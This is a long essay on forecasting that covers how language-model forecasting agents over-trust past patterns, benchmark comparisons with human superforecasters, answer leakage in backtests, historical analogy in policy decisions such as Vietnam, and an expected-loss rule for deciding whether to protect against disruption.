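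Mittermaier (2026) explains in *The role of theory in conflict prediction* that researchers usually test a conflict model by hiding the most recent year of data and forecasting it. Most wars in that year will have begun earlier, so the test mainly rewards predicting that existing wars will continue. Georgia Tech quotes David Muchlinski, who entered a conflict forecasting competition, as saying that the ultimate goal is at least a year's warning of something like the war in Ukraine or the one between Israel and Hamas. To test for that, researchers would have to hide every war of one type, such as all invasions of one state by another, and check whether the model still raises its risk estimates before them. If it does so only when trained on other invasions, it needs precedents, and there are few invasions to learn from. If it fails even with that training, its features probably leave out what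 comes before an invasion, and more years of the same data are unlikely to help.

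## Language-model agents that trust a pattern after it has broken

Counts of past deaths could not show that Russian troops were gathering at Ukraine's border, but a program that reads the news can find such facts. Developers now build forecasting agents around large language models, which can read about almost any subject. The model chooses which past events to compare with the present, without being given a similarity measure, and explains its choice in ordinary sentences, so a reader can often see where a comparison went wrong.

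### From a question to a probability

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe a typical agent in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Its developers give a language model a question, the exact conditions for a yes, and two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading pages. The model searches, reads, takes notes and searches again, for up to ten rounds, then writes a short explanation and a probability. A typical question takes five or six minutes and 10 to 20 searches and page reads, and costs less than a dollar.

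In one of their examples, from October 2025, the question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a new national strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that the union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October. It first counted this as a yes, then corrected itself because the strike had started two days too early. It then looked for what usually follows a warning strike and noted that most recent ones had led to indefinite strikes, including one of about eight months in 2022. It also noted progress on five of the union's seven demands. It forecast a 72% chance of a yes.

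The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed a new agreement in December, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.52. Liptay and colleagues also built a more accurate forecaster, using methods such as averaging several runs and correcting known biases, and its forecast of 30% scores 0.09. Both forecasts drew on the union's past behaviour. The agent's was based on how warning strikes had ended, while the better one also accounted for the several weeks' grace the union usually gives the government after suspending a strike, and for universities closing at Christmas. For an agent, choosing among such patterns is equivalent to choosing a similarity measure.

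### Agents against expert forecasters

Metaculus has run tournaments since 2024 between AI agents, which it calls bots, and a team of Pros, people it selects for their forecasting records. For each question it calculates

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for it)

and averages the results. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.3 means that they gave it 69.8%.

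| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. However, the bot team combines the ten best bots, and four of the ten Pros still finished above every individual bot.

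Results on ForecastBench, another test, were similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. The systems did best on questions about data series, such as whether an interest rate will rise. The institute suggests that language models have an advantage there because the work is largely looking up figures and establishing base rates.

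This comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that ForecastBench shows the systems the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In August, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price.

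Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded in November that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest. The Metaculus results fit rough equality between AI and the best people better than a lead for either side.

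### Three patterns that ended

An agent can be this accurate overall and still make errors that few people would make. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6 agents from October 2025. FutureSearch, where Liptay and his colleagues work, sells AI forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Had the agent found the fact that ended the pattern? |
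|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the EU amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again by the end of 2025? | 95% | No | 0.90 | Yes |
| Would the Argentine peso's official rate fall at least 8% between 15 October and the end of the year? | 85% | No | 0.72 | Yes |
| Would at least 1.3 million people vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election? | 25% | Yes | 0.56 | Not reported |

The EU had amended its sanctions in February, April, July and September, and the agent expected the series to continue. But the September package was a comprehensive overhaul, timed to meet a legal deadline in mid-October, and the earlier amendments had been building towards it. After adopting it, the EU had no reason to act again that year, and the next amendment came in March 2026. The agent had found both the package and the deadline in its research. It noted that the overhaul might reduce the need for further action, but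 dismissed a pause because it "contradicts established patterns". A repeat run also gave 95%.

Even without the overhaul, 95% was too high if the agent relied only on the 2025 amendments, because four amendments have only three gaps between them. A common rule of thumb for such short records is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%.

The peso had lost 6.5% in five days and needed to fall only a little further to reach 8%, and the agent extended the trend. It had noted that a midterm election was six days away with the incumbent's side leading. A win for that side would normally strengthen the currency. The vote went as expected, the peso gained roughly 10% the next day, and it ended the year only about 5% down. That was three percentage points short of the threshold, so a forecast of around 50% would have been reasonable. The agent's mistake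 was to be confident that a panic before an election would continue after it.

In New York, no mayoral election had reached 1.3 million votes since 2001, but about 2.2 million people voted in November 2025. Most of the earlier races were uncompetitive, and about 1.4 million voters could not take part in the parties' primaries. In 2025 an independent candidate campaigned specifically for these voters, and turnout in the primary matched that of recent general elections. FutureSearch does not report whether the agent had found these facts.

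In all three cases, the mechanism had changed. The figures in each record were accurate, but the legal deadline, panic or one-sided contest that produced them was gone. A similarity threshold would not have stopped the agent, because the EU's last four amendments are the closest match to its next one.

FutureSearch picked these cases from a set of failures, and because it sells forecasts, it has an interest in showing that an ordinary agent needs improving. Even good forecasts of 95% fail one time in 20. The EU case is fairly strong evidence of a reasoning error, because the agent had the decisive fact and recorded why it mattered, but the other two cases are weaker evidence. FutureSearch says it has seen agents rely too heavily on history more often than they rely on it too little, but it gives no count.

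### Looking for an error rate

The paper by Liptay and colleagues comes closest to counting these failures. They tested agents on BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions from October to December 2025. Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 forecasts by the Opus 4.6 agent. About half were its worst by Brier score, and the rest were those that trailed the team's better forecaster by the most. That forecaster had also worked without knowing the outcomes. Comparing the two limits hindsight bias, because a forecast is more likely to contain an avoidable error if another forecaster did better with the same information.

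The reviewers found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts they reviewed. One type was extending a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it. The paper gives no separate figure for this type, so the reviewers found it in at most 24 of the 1,417 forecasts, or under 2%. The true number could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 1,287, and an agent can trust a broken pattern and still be right by luck.

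The agent's calibration also suggests that the error was not widespread. Its overall Brier score was 0.131, of which poor calibration accounted for only 0.005. If it had regularly given 95% to patterns that had ended, its 95% forecasts would have come true much less than 95% of the time. However, errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

An agent can also miss the reason that a pattern will end. Throughout 2025, a bill on recycling and reuse kept appearing on the agenda of Brazil's lower house without coming to a vote. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and its government wanted the bill as a showpiece. The house passed it 12 days before the summit. The agent had made 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and none about the summit. In a second run it found the connection to the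 summit but raised its forecast only to 35%. The better forecaster gave 70%.

There is also no measured rate for the opposite error, overpredicting disaster, which language models might be expected to make because news favours dramatic events. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes a different error, despite its title. The agent pictured the most extreme version of an event, argued correctly that this was unlikely, and gave the same low probability to every milder version. It put the chance of a US drone strike or airstrike in Venezuela by the end of 2025 at 15%, citing air defences, opposition in Congress and too few troops for an invasion. On 24 December a CIA drone hit an empty dock there, which made the answer yes.

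The agent made the same mistake when it gave a 7% chance to any UN nuclear inspection in Iran outside the Bushehr power plant, and a 3% chance to the announcement of direct talks between Israel and Lebanon. Both happened, in modest forms. The Brier scores for the three forecasts are, in order, 0.72, 0.86 and 0.94. But in the Nigerian and Argentine cases, the agent expected trouble that did not happen.

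### How news corrects and misleads

FABench, a set of 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, tests how much searching improves a forecast. Wang, Wang and Deng (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026) posed the questions to eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered once from memory and again after searching news and web pages published before that date. Searching improved every model's average score. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, went from a Brier score of about 0.21 to 0.17.

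The team also averaged the eight models' scores on each question and compared them with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

| From memory | With search | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than 50% forecast | Better | 41 |
| Better | Worse than 50% forecast | 11 |
| Worse than 50% forecast | Worse than 50% forecast | 76 |
| Better | Better | 159 |

Searching corrected the models' forecasts on nearly four times as many questions as it spoiled them. But on about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse than a constant forecast of 50% whether or not they searched, and on 28 of those questions no model beat it.

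When models forecast the Bank of Korea's 16 July decision, search helped them stop relying on an outdated pattern. The bank had kept its interest rate at 2.50% for many meetings in a row, and from memory the models gave another hold a probability of 60% to 83%. When they searched, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that the governor had given guidance on future rates, and that inflation was speeding up. Every model then gave a hold a probability of at most 30%. The bank raised the rate, and the models' Brier scores were 0.09 or less with search, compared with 0.36 to 0.69 from memory.

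The EU agent's research also contained the relevant fact. A likely reason for the different results is that the Korean news directly concerned the coming decision, whereas the EU agent had to infer that a completed overhaul left nothing to amend.

Sometimes the models applied correct evidence to the wrong case. One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Searching lowered every model's forecast, to 35% or less in the full version of the test. In the records the team checked, the models had found that a gold Trump coin would take months to produce and assumed the same of every Trump coin. But the Mint released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. The gold coin was a misleading analogue because it had the same subject and maker but a different production process.

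Search also cannot help when every published forecast is wrong. The models gave a probability of 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, in line with the industry's forecasts. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. The team examined only eight questions in this detail, from an earlier run of the test, so the cases show how such errors happen but not how often.

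News can also lead a model to abandon a pattern that still holds. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four older models 150 questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten short news extracts per question. The table averages the four models' results, with 25 questions in each category.

| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
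| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

Overall the news made almost no difference, because gains in some categories offset losses in others. With so few questions, chance could explain much of the variation between categories. The paper also gives Brier scores, but at least one looks wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly and has a score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score would have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some models may have reported their confidence in the answer instead of the probability of a yes.

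Karkar and Chopra identify three ways in which news turned right answers into wrong ones. One is *recency bias*, in which the latest headlines outweighed the longer record. Without news, one model correctly forecast that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, because the index was stuck near 6,000. After reading about record highs, it changed its answer to yes. Another is *rumour overweighting*, in which a model read headlines that US tariffs on China were likely to reach 150% and wrongly forecast that they would exceed that level by the end of June.

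In *definition drift*, news changed the model's interpretation of the question. One question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, a model correctly answered yes because they usually did. The search returned news extracts mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With these extracts, the model considered the wrong event and answered incorrectly, even though the programme's usual pattern still held.

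### The average value of a base rate

These failures include trusting history too much and trusting it too little, so telling an agent to trust it less would prevent some and cause others. Suppose that patterns like the EU's continue 95 times out of 100. An agent that always gives them a 95% chance of continuing has an average Brier score of 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.05, even though it scores 0.90 on each of the five that end. A more cautious agent that always gives 80% does worse, with an average of 0.07. It would do better only if the patterns continued less than 87.5% of the time.

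The direct evidence for base rates is positive but weak. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024 with 100 questions. One prompt had the model start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the case at hand. Brier scores were typically between 0.21 and 0.23, and this prompt improved them by 0.011. A similar prompt about frequencies improved them by 0.014, more than any other. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

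Other instructions to compare cases did even less. Asking for analogies improved the score by 0.002, and asking for several different classes of past event improved it by 0.004. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from an initial probability and updating it with each piece of evidence, made the score 0.030 worse, a significant effect. Forecasts under that prompt were further from 50% than under any other. A base rate may therefore help more by keeping the models away from unjustified extremes than through the procedure itself.

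Such instructions are common in practice. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In its spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. A forecaster who answered 33% every time would have scored 0.22, slightly better than one who always answered 50%.

Human forecasters gain from the same habit. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders increasingly expected the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the central bank had not signalled that it would stop, and their forecasts were right. This is only one example, and the firm chose it itself.

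Liptay and colleagues built a better forecaster than the Opus 4.6 agent, and the differences between the two may be the most useful evidence. They had another model rank ten features of good forecasting by their prominence in each written explanation. The table shows how often three of these features ranked in the top three.

| Feature | Better forecaster | Opus 4.6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past cases | 39% | 34% |
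| Considering how the forecast could turn out wrong | 38% | 10% |
| Considering other points of view | 20% | 5% |

The better forecaster relied on past cases slightly more than the agent did. It differed mainly in looking much more often for reasons its own forecast might fail, which would have exposed the EU's completed overhaul. The ranking is subjective, and the better forecaster's explanations follow a set structure that probably makes such reasons more prominent. But the result fits the individual cases, in which the agents found real patterns but didn't properly check whether the causes were still present.

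### Questions that somebody thought to ask

The tests measure accuracy on questions drawn from ordinary news. In FABench, many questions come from company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics, and half of all questions closed within about two months. Most of these events recur, so they have many good precedents. Good Judgment makes the same complaint about ForecastBench, whose questions about one-off events include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. The institute had written in July that such questions often require judgement about novel events, but a scoring contest between two footballers is less novel than an epidemic that closes most of a country's shops.

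The tests also mostly leave out events that surprise everyone, because someone has to think of a question before an agent can answer it. In January 2020, a question writer might have asked whether the S&P 500 would fall 10%, but few would have asked whether most Americans would soon live under orders that closed shops.

Some tests remove surprises more directly. Wang and colleagues describe Hindcast, which includes only past prediction-market questions where Reddit posts had strongly supported the side that later won. An agent that trusts the common view will do well on such a set.

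Even if unprecedented events were included, they would barely change the average score. Suppose that 14 of the 1,417 questions in BTF-2 concerned such events and the agent scored 0.90 on every one. Its average would rise from 0.131 to about 0.139, roughly the difference that Liptay and colleagues found between two successive versions of Google's Gemini model. A complete failure on the unprecedented cases would therefore look like a slightly weaker model. The BTF-2 questions also all come from a single period of less than three months.

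Matching human forecasters doesn't guarantee much here either, because both can be wrong in the same way. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. AI has since solved one. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, but he adds that such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in one direction are much harder to explain as bad luck.

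Forecasts of distant events may be impossible to check for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system forecast 7%, a competitor's system 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. This agreement shows that the three reasoned alike, probably from the failure of 50 years of vaccine research, but it doesn't show that they were right.

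### Leaked answers

Most large tests of agents are *backtests*, in which an agent forecasts past events as if it did not know what happened. Backtests give researchers immediate results, but information about the outcome can leak to the agent in several ways.

- **Training.** A model may have learned the outcome from its training texts. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 on their questions.
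- **Search.** Search engines often return pages from after the cutoff date. Karkar and Chopra found such articles even though they had set a date limit, and removed them.
- **Ranking.** Even when every page is old enough, a live search engine may put first those that later events made prominent. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with the search tool in BTF-2.
- **Question writing.** Some researchers generate questions from articles that report the outcome. In one such set, OpenForesight, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer until the researchers edited them.

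Leaks make surprising events look much easier to forecast than they were. If an agent with no leaked information gives 95% to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.0025, which a leak could hardly improve. If it gives 5% to an event that then happens, its score is 0.90, and a leak could reduce that to almost zero. The most surprising events also tend to receive the most coverage afterwards, so a model is particularly likely to have seen them in training. An agent trained on texts from 2021 could forecast the crash of February 2020 very well, but this would not show how well it handles an event without precedent.

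Researchers have several ways to keep agents from knowing the outcomes in advance. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the successor to BTF-2, in which agents research 1,907 resolved questions in a frozen snapshot of the internet. The snapshot keeps agents from seeing later pages, but they may still know outcomes from training. For FABench, Wang and colleagues chose a date after the models' training cutoffs, as stated by developers or estimated by the team. From memory alone, even the best model did only a little better than always answering 50%, which suggests that the models did not know the outcomes.

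The FABench team also had a separate model check each web page for information from after the cutoff, without seeing the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 results. A more thorough repeat check of 3,087 pages found such information in only 14 that had passed the first check. An archive of pages saved before the cutoff, which cannot leak, gave about four-fifths of the gain from searching, so leaks can explain only a small part of the improvement. The team acknowledges one remaining flaw, that the writers of some questions could see the outcomes.

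The surest way to keep answers from leaking to the model is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as Metaculus does in its tournaments. But the results take months, and an unprecedented event can count only if it happens while a suitable question is open.

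## Using an AI forecast in a strategic decision

People relied too heavily on past patterns long before anyone built a forecasting agent. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) examines how US officials reasoned before they went to war in Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that leaders use history not only to justify decisions they have already made but also to reason, for instance about what kind of problem they face and what to do about it.

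Officials compared Vietnam mainly with three earlier crises. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the usual lesson was never to appease an aggressor. In Korea, from 1950, the United States drove back a communist invasion, which made gradual escalation look promising. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French army. According to chapter notes on *Analogies at War*, Dien Bien Phu was a warning, but the other two cases overshadowed it.

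A similarity measure based on place, opponent and date would have ranked Dien Bien Phu first. Officials had some reason to discount the comparison, since France was a weaker power fighting to keep a colony. But the notes also list surface resemblance and neglect of contrary evidence among the causes of the error. Khong regards analogies as indispensable but thinks deep biases limit how much people can improve at using them. Carroll and Sørensen (2024) observe that managers also reason by analogy throughout strategic planning, although many logicians consider it a weak form of argument.

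### Listing the differences

According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986), held that policymakers will reason from history whatever anyone advises, so they should learn to do it better and use several analogues instead of one hackneyed one. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) describes the practice. For each analogue, the decision-maker writes down the similarities to the present, the differences, and what both imply.

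| Analogue | Similar | Different | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | A government used force or threats to gain territory | Germany was the strongest power in Europe, and North Vietnam was a small, poor country | Giving way might cost much less |
| Korea, 1950 | Communist north, non-communist south, China next door | In Korea an army crossed a border, while many fighters in South Vietnam were guerrillas already inside it | Troops would have no front line to hold |
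| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Same country, same opponent | US forces were far stronger than the French | The US might win battles and still not outlast its opponent |

Some analogues are hard to examine calmly. *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015) quotes Neustadt and May on the outbreak of the Korean War, when everyone saw a repeat of the 1930s and found the comparison "irresistible". The Korean War then became a precedent for Vietnam.

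Neustadt and May also advise looking into the history of the present problem. In one of their examples, retold in the New York Review of Books, in 1979 the Carter administration mistook a Soviet brigade in Cuba for a new act of aggression. Nobody in the administration had asked when the brigade arrived, and it had been there since the early 1960s. An arms control treaty with Moscow lost support in the Senate during the quarrel, and Carter withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

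### The class or the case

The method leaves open how much weight the differences deserve, and researchers disagree about this. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that people usually focus on the case in front of them and would forecast better if they asked what happens in cases of that kind. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) illustrates the distinction with a climate treaty. A forecaster can ask how likely the United States is to sign the Kyoto Protocol, or how often it signs treaties that bring certain harm to its interests in return for uncertain benefits.

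Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Bent Flyvbjerg applied the idea to business plans and construction projects, arguing that planners see each project as unique and so claim too often that this time is different. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, quote an article in which Flyvbjerg, Lovallo and a colleague argue that large investments finished on time and within budget are probably the exception. Executives blame complications, but the three consider these foreseeable. A planner can always list real differences between a new tunnel and earlier ones, but the planners of the earlier tunnels could have done the same, and their projects still overran.

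Critics answer that the choice of class decides the result. The class in the Kyoto example almost settles the answer, because hardly any government would sign a treaty that brings certain harm. A class of environmental treaties that the United States had helped to negotiate would give a much higher figure. (The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified the treaty.) Green and Armstrong met this objection when they used analogies to forecast the outcome of what they called "alarm" over global warming. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the general approach as appealing but the execution as "disturbingly flawed". A class of past alarms is likely to contain many false ones, far more than a class of past findings in physics would. The banks that compared the 2026 Iran war with past geopolitical shocks,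 or with past oil shocks, faced the same choice of class.

On ordinary questions the evidence favours Kahneman's side. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about technology, weapons and the climate. After 38 of the questions had resolved, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that individual forecasters had failed to beat two simple programs, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. In such cases the right reference class is fairly obvious. When it isn't, a decision-maker can make a forecast from each plausible class and see whether the decision changes. If oil shocks and geopolitical shocks both point to holding the shares, the decision-maker doesn't need to settle which class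 is right.

### Experts who had to list their analogues

Green and Armstrong also tested whether people forecast better when they have to use analogues systematically. They collected eight real conflicts that were obscure or disguised, including a nurses' pay strike, a hostile takeover and two nations preparing for war. Participants read a description and chose among three to six possible outcomes.

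In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), each expert listed past situations like the one described, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the options. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not override their own analogues.

| Forecasters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% |
| Novices without a method | 29% |
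| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts with structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experience alone did not make experts more accurate. Those with at least five years in conflict management were right 29% of the time, and those with less were right 36% of the time. Accuracy also varied greatly between conflicts. Unaided experts were right about the nurses 73% of the time but about a protest by artists only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

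The 60% figure comes from a self-selected group. Experts who could name two analogies and knew one first-hand may have had easier conflicts to forecast, or may have been better forecasters anyway. The rise from 32% to 46% is stronger evidence, although at 46% the method is still wrong more than half the time.

Green and Armstrong also tested a simple version of the class approach. They asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way, and asked others to pick the most likely outcome. Both groups were right 33% of the time. The students had no record of such situations to count, so the result is evidence that rewording a question doesn't improve forecasts, but little evidence about the value of real base rates.

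Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast how many people would take part in two unprecedented government schemes. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Recalling analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% compared with unaided judgement. An anonymous two-round survey improved it by 27%, and a dinner discussion in which five experts pooled their analogies improved it by 54.4%. The last figure comes from a single group, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help. Experts who recalled two or three analogies, or very similar ones, did better. Litsiou and colleagues found the same ranking of methods with a disguised space mission.

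### Human forecasters and the pace of AI

A decision-maker who distrusts an AI forecast and turns to human experts will often find that even highly regarded ones disagree on basic questions. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters after noticing in the 1980s how far leading analysts differed on the course of the Cold War.

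Human forecasters have also done badly on a recent unprecedented development, the progress of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, but it did so in April.

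Forecasts about mathematics missed by the widest margin. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Problem in September 2026.

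Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some were informal remarks. The institute's 2022 tournament fixed its questions in advance, and its results on AI agree with his. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50.

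Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, expected faster progress than anyone has seen. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised that estimate to 75%.

Todd's account of his own errors shows how hard it was to choose which past trend to extrapolate. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, which was reasonable at the time, but the faster one continued.

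Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends using superforecasters and AI together. The firm sells superforecasts, but the tournament gives its advice some support, since taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but it would not have removed the error in the forecasts about AI, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

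Track records are also a poor guide to distant questions. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of global catastrophe by 2100, so a leader cannot use recent accuracy to decide which side to believe.

### Where people already use AI forecasts

Some of the best-documented users of AI forecasts are traders and weather services, such as the US National Hurricane Center. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder at a June 2026 conference on prediction markets said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's writer believes them, but people whose programs lost money had less reason to attend and talk about it.

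Traders and weather services can use a forecaster that is right on average, because they act on many forecasts, learn the outcomes quickly and can drop a program that stops working. Wilson reports that the best agents score close to professionals, which is a good reason to use AI in such work. A company deciding whether to move a factory, or a government deciding whether to prepare for a blockade, makes the decision once and may not learn for years whether the forecast was sound. It needs a decision rule that accounts for the consequences of a wrong forecast.

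### When protection is worth its cost

Suppose a manufacturer buys a key part from a single foreign supplier. Arranging a second supplier would cost $10 million, and a halt in deliveries would cost $100 million. Based on how often such deliveries have stopped in the past, a forecasting program estimates a 5% chance of a halt in the coming year.

If the company arranges a second supplier, it pays the cost C whatever happens. If it does not, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is smaller than p × L, or

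p > C / L

C/L is 10/100, or 10%. A 5% risk is below that, so the company should do nothing. Mueller and Rauh applied the same rule to preventing wars, but allowed for the fact that prevention often fails.

The 5% assumes that the future will be like the cases in the library. Now suppose that the supplier's country has just passed a law letting its government block exports of the part. No past case includes such a law. Let q be the probability that the record still applies, p_old the chance of a halt if it does, and p_new the chance if it does not. Then

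p = q × p_old + (1 − q) × p_new

If q is 80% and p_new is 50%, then p = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 4% + 10% = 14%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the company should arrange the second supplier. It would not have done so based on the program's 5% forecast alone.

The company only needs to know whether p_new is above the level at which the decision changes. With q at 80%, that level is 30%, the solution to 4% + 0.2 × p_new = 10%.

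| Chance that the record applies (q) | p if p_new is 10% | p if p_new is 30% | p if p_new is 50% | Protect if p_new is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 7.3% | never |
| 90% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 80% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 30% |
| 60% | 7% | 15% | 23% | 17.5% |

At 95%, the expense would not be justified even if a halt were certain under the new law. Improving the program would make little difference, because most of the risk comes from the situation that the record does not cover. If better data cut p_old from 5% to 4%, the combined figure would fall only from 14% to 13.2%.

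The formula can lower a forecast as well as raise one. The agent that gave 95% to a further EU amendment had read that a comprehensive overhaul had just passed. If it had assigned a 70% chance that the overhaul had ended the series, with a 5% chance of another amendment in that case and 95% otherwise, its forecast would have been 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5% = 32%, and its Brier score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.90.

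The result can also reverse if the new conditions make the loss larger or protection less effective. If a government ban would cost $300 million because it would also close the alternatives, the expected loss is 0.04 × 100 + 0.10 × 300 = $34 million. If the second supplier buys raw material from the same country and would avert only half the loss under a ban, protection saves 0.04 × 100 + 0.10 × 50 = $9 million, less than it costs. The rule also treats a certain loss of $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad, but a company that a $100 million loss would bankrupt should protect itself at a lower probability.

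### Finding q and p_new

Both numbers are guesses. A cautious manager can always imagine a p_new high enough to justify spending money, and people who claim too often that this time is different will set q too low. But to use the formula, they have to state how likely and how harmful the difference is, so colleagues can challenge each figure.

One way to estimate q is to count how often the old record still held after similar changes. If deliveries carried on as usual after three earlier laws of this kind, the rule of thumb for short records gives 80%, as it did for the EU's sanctions amendments. With so few cases, the estimate could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. A company with a longer record could set aside every case that followed such a law and test how well the remaining cases forecast them. Several people can also write down their own estimates of q before discussing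 them.

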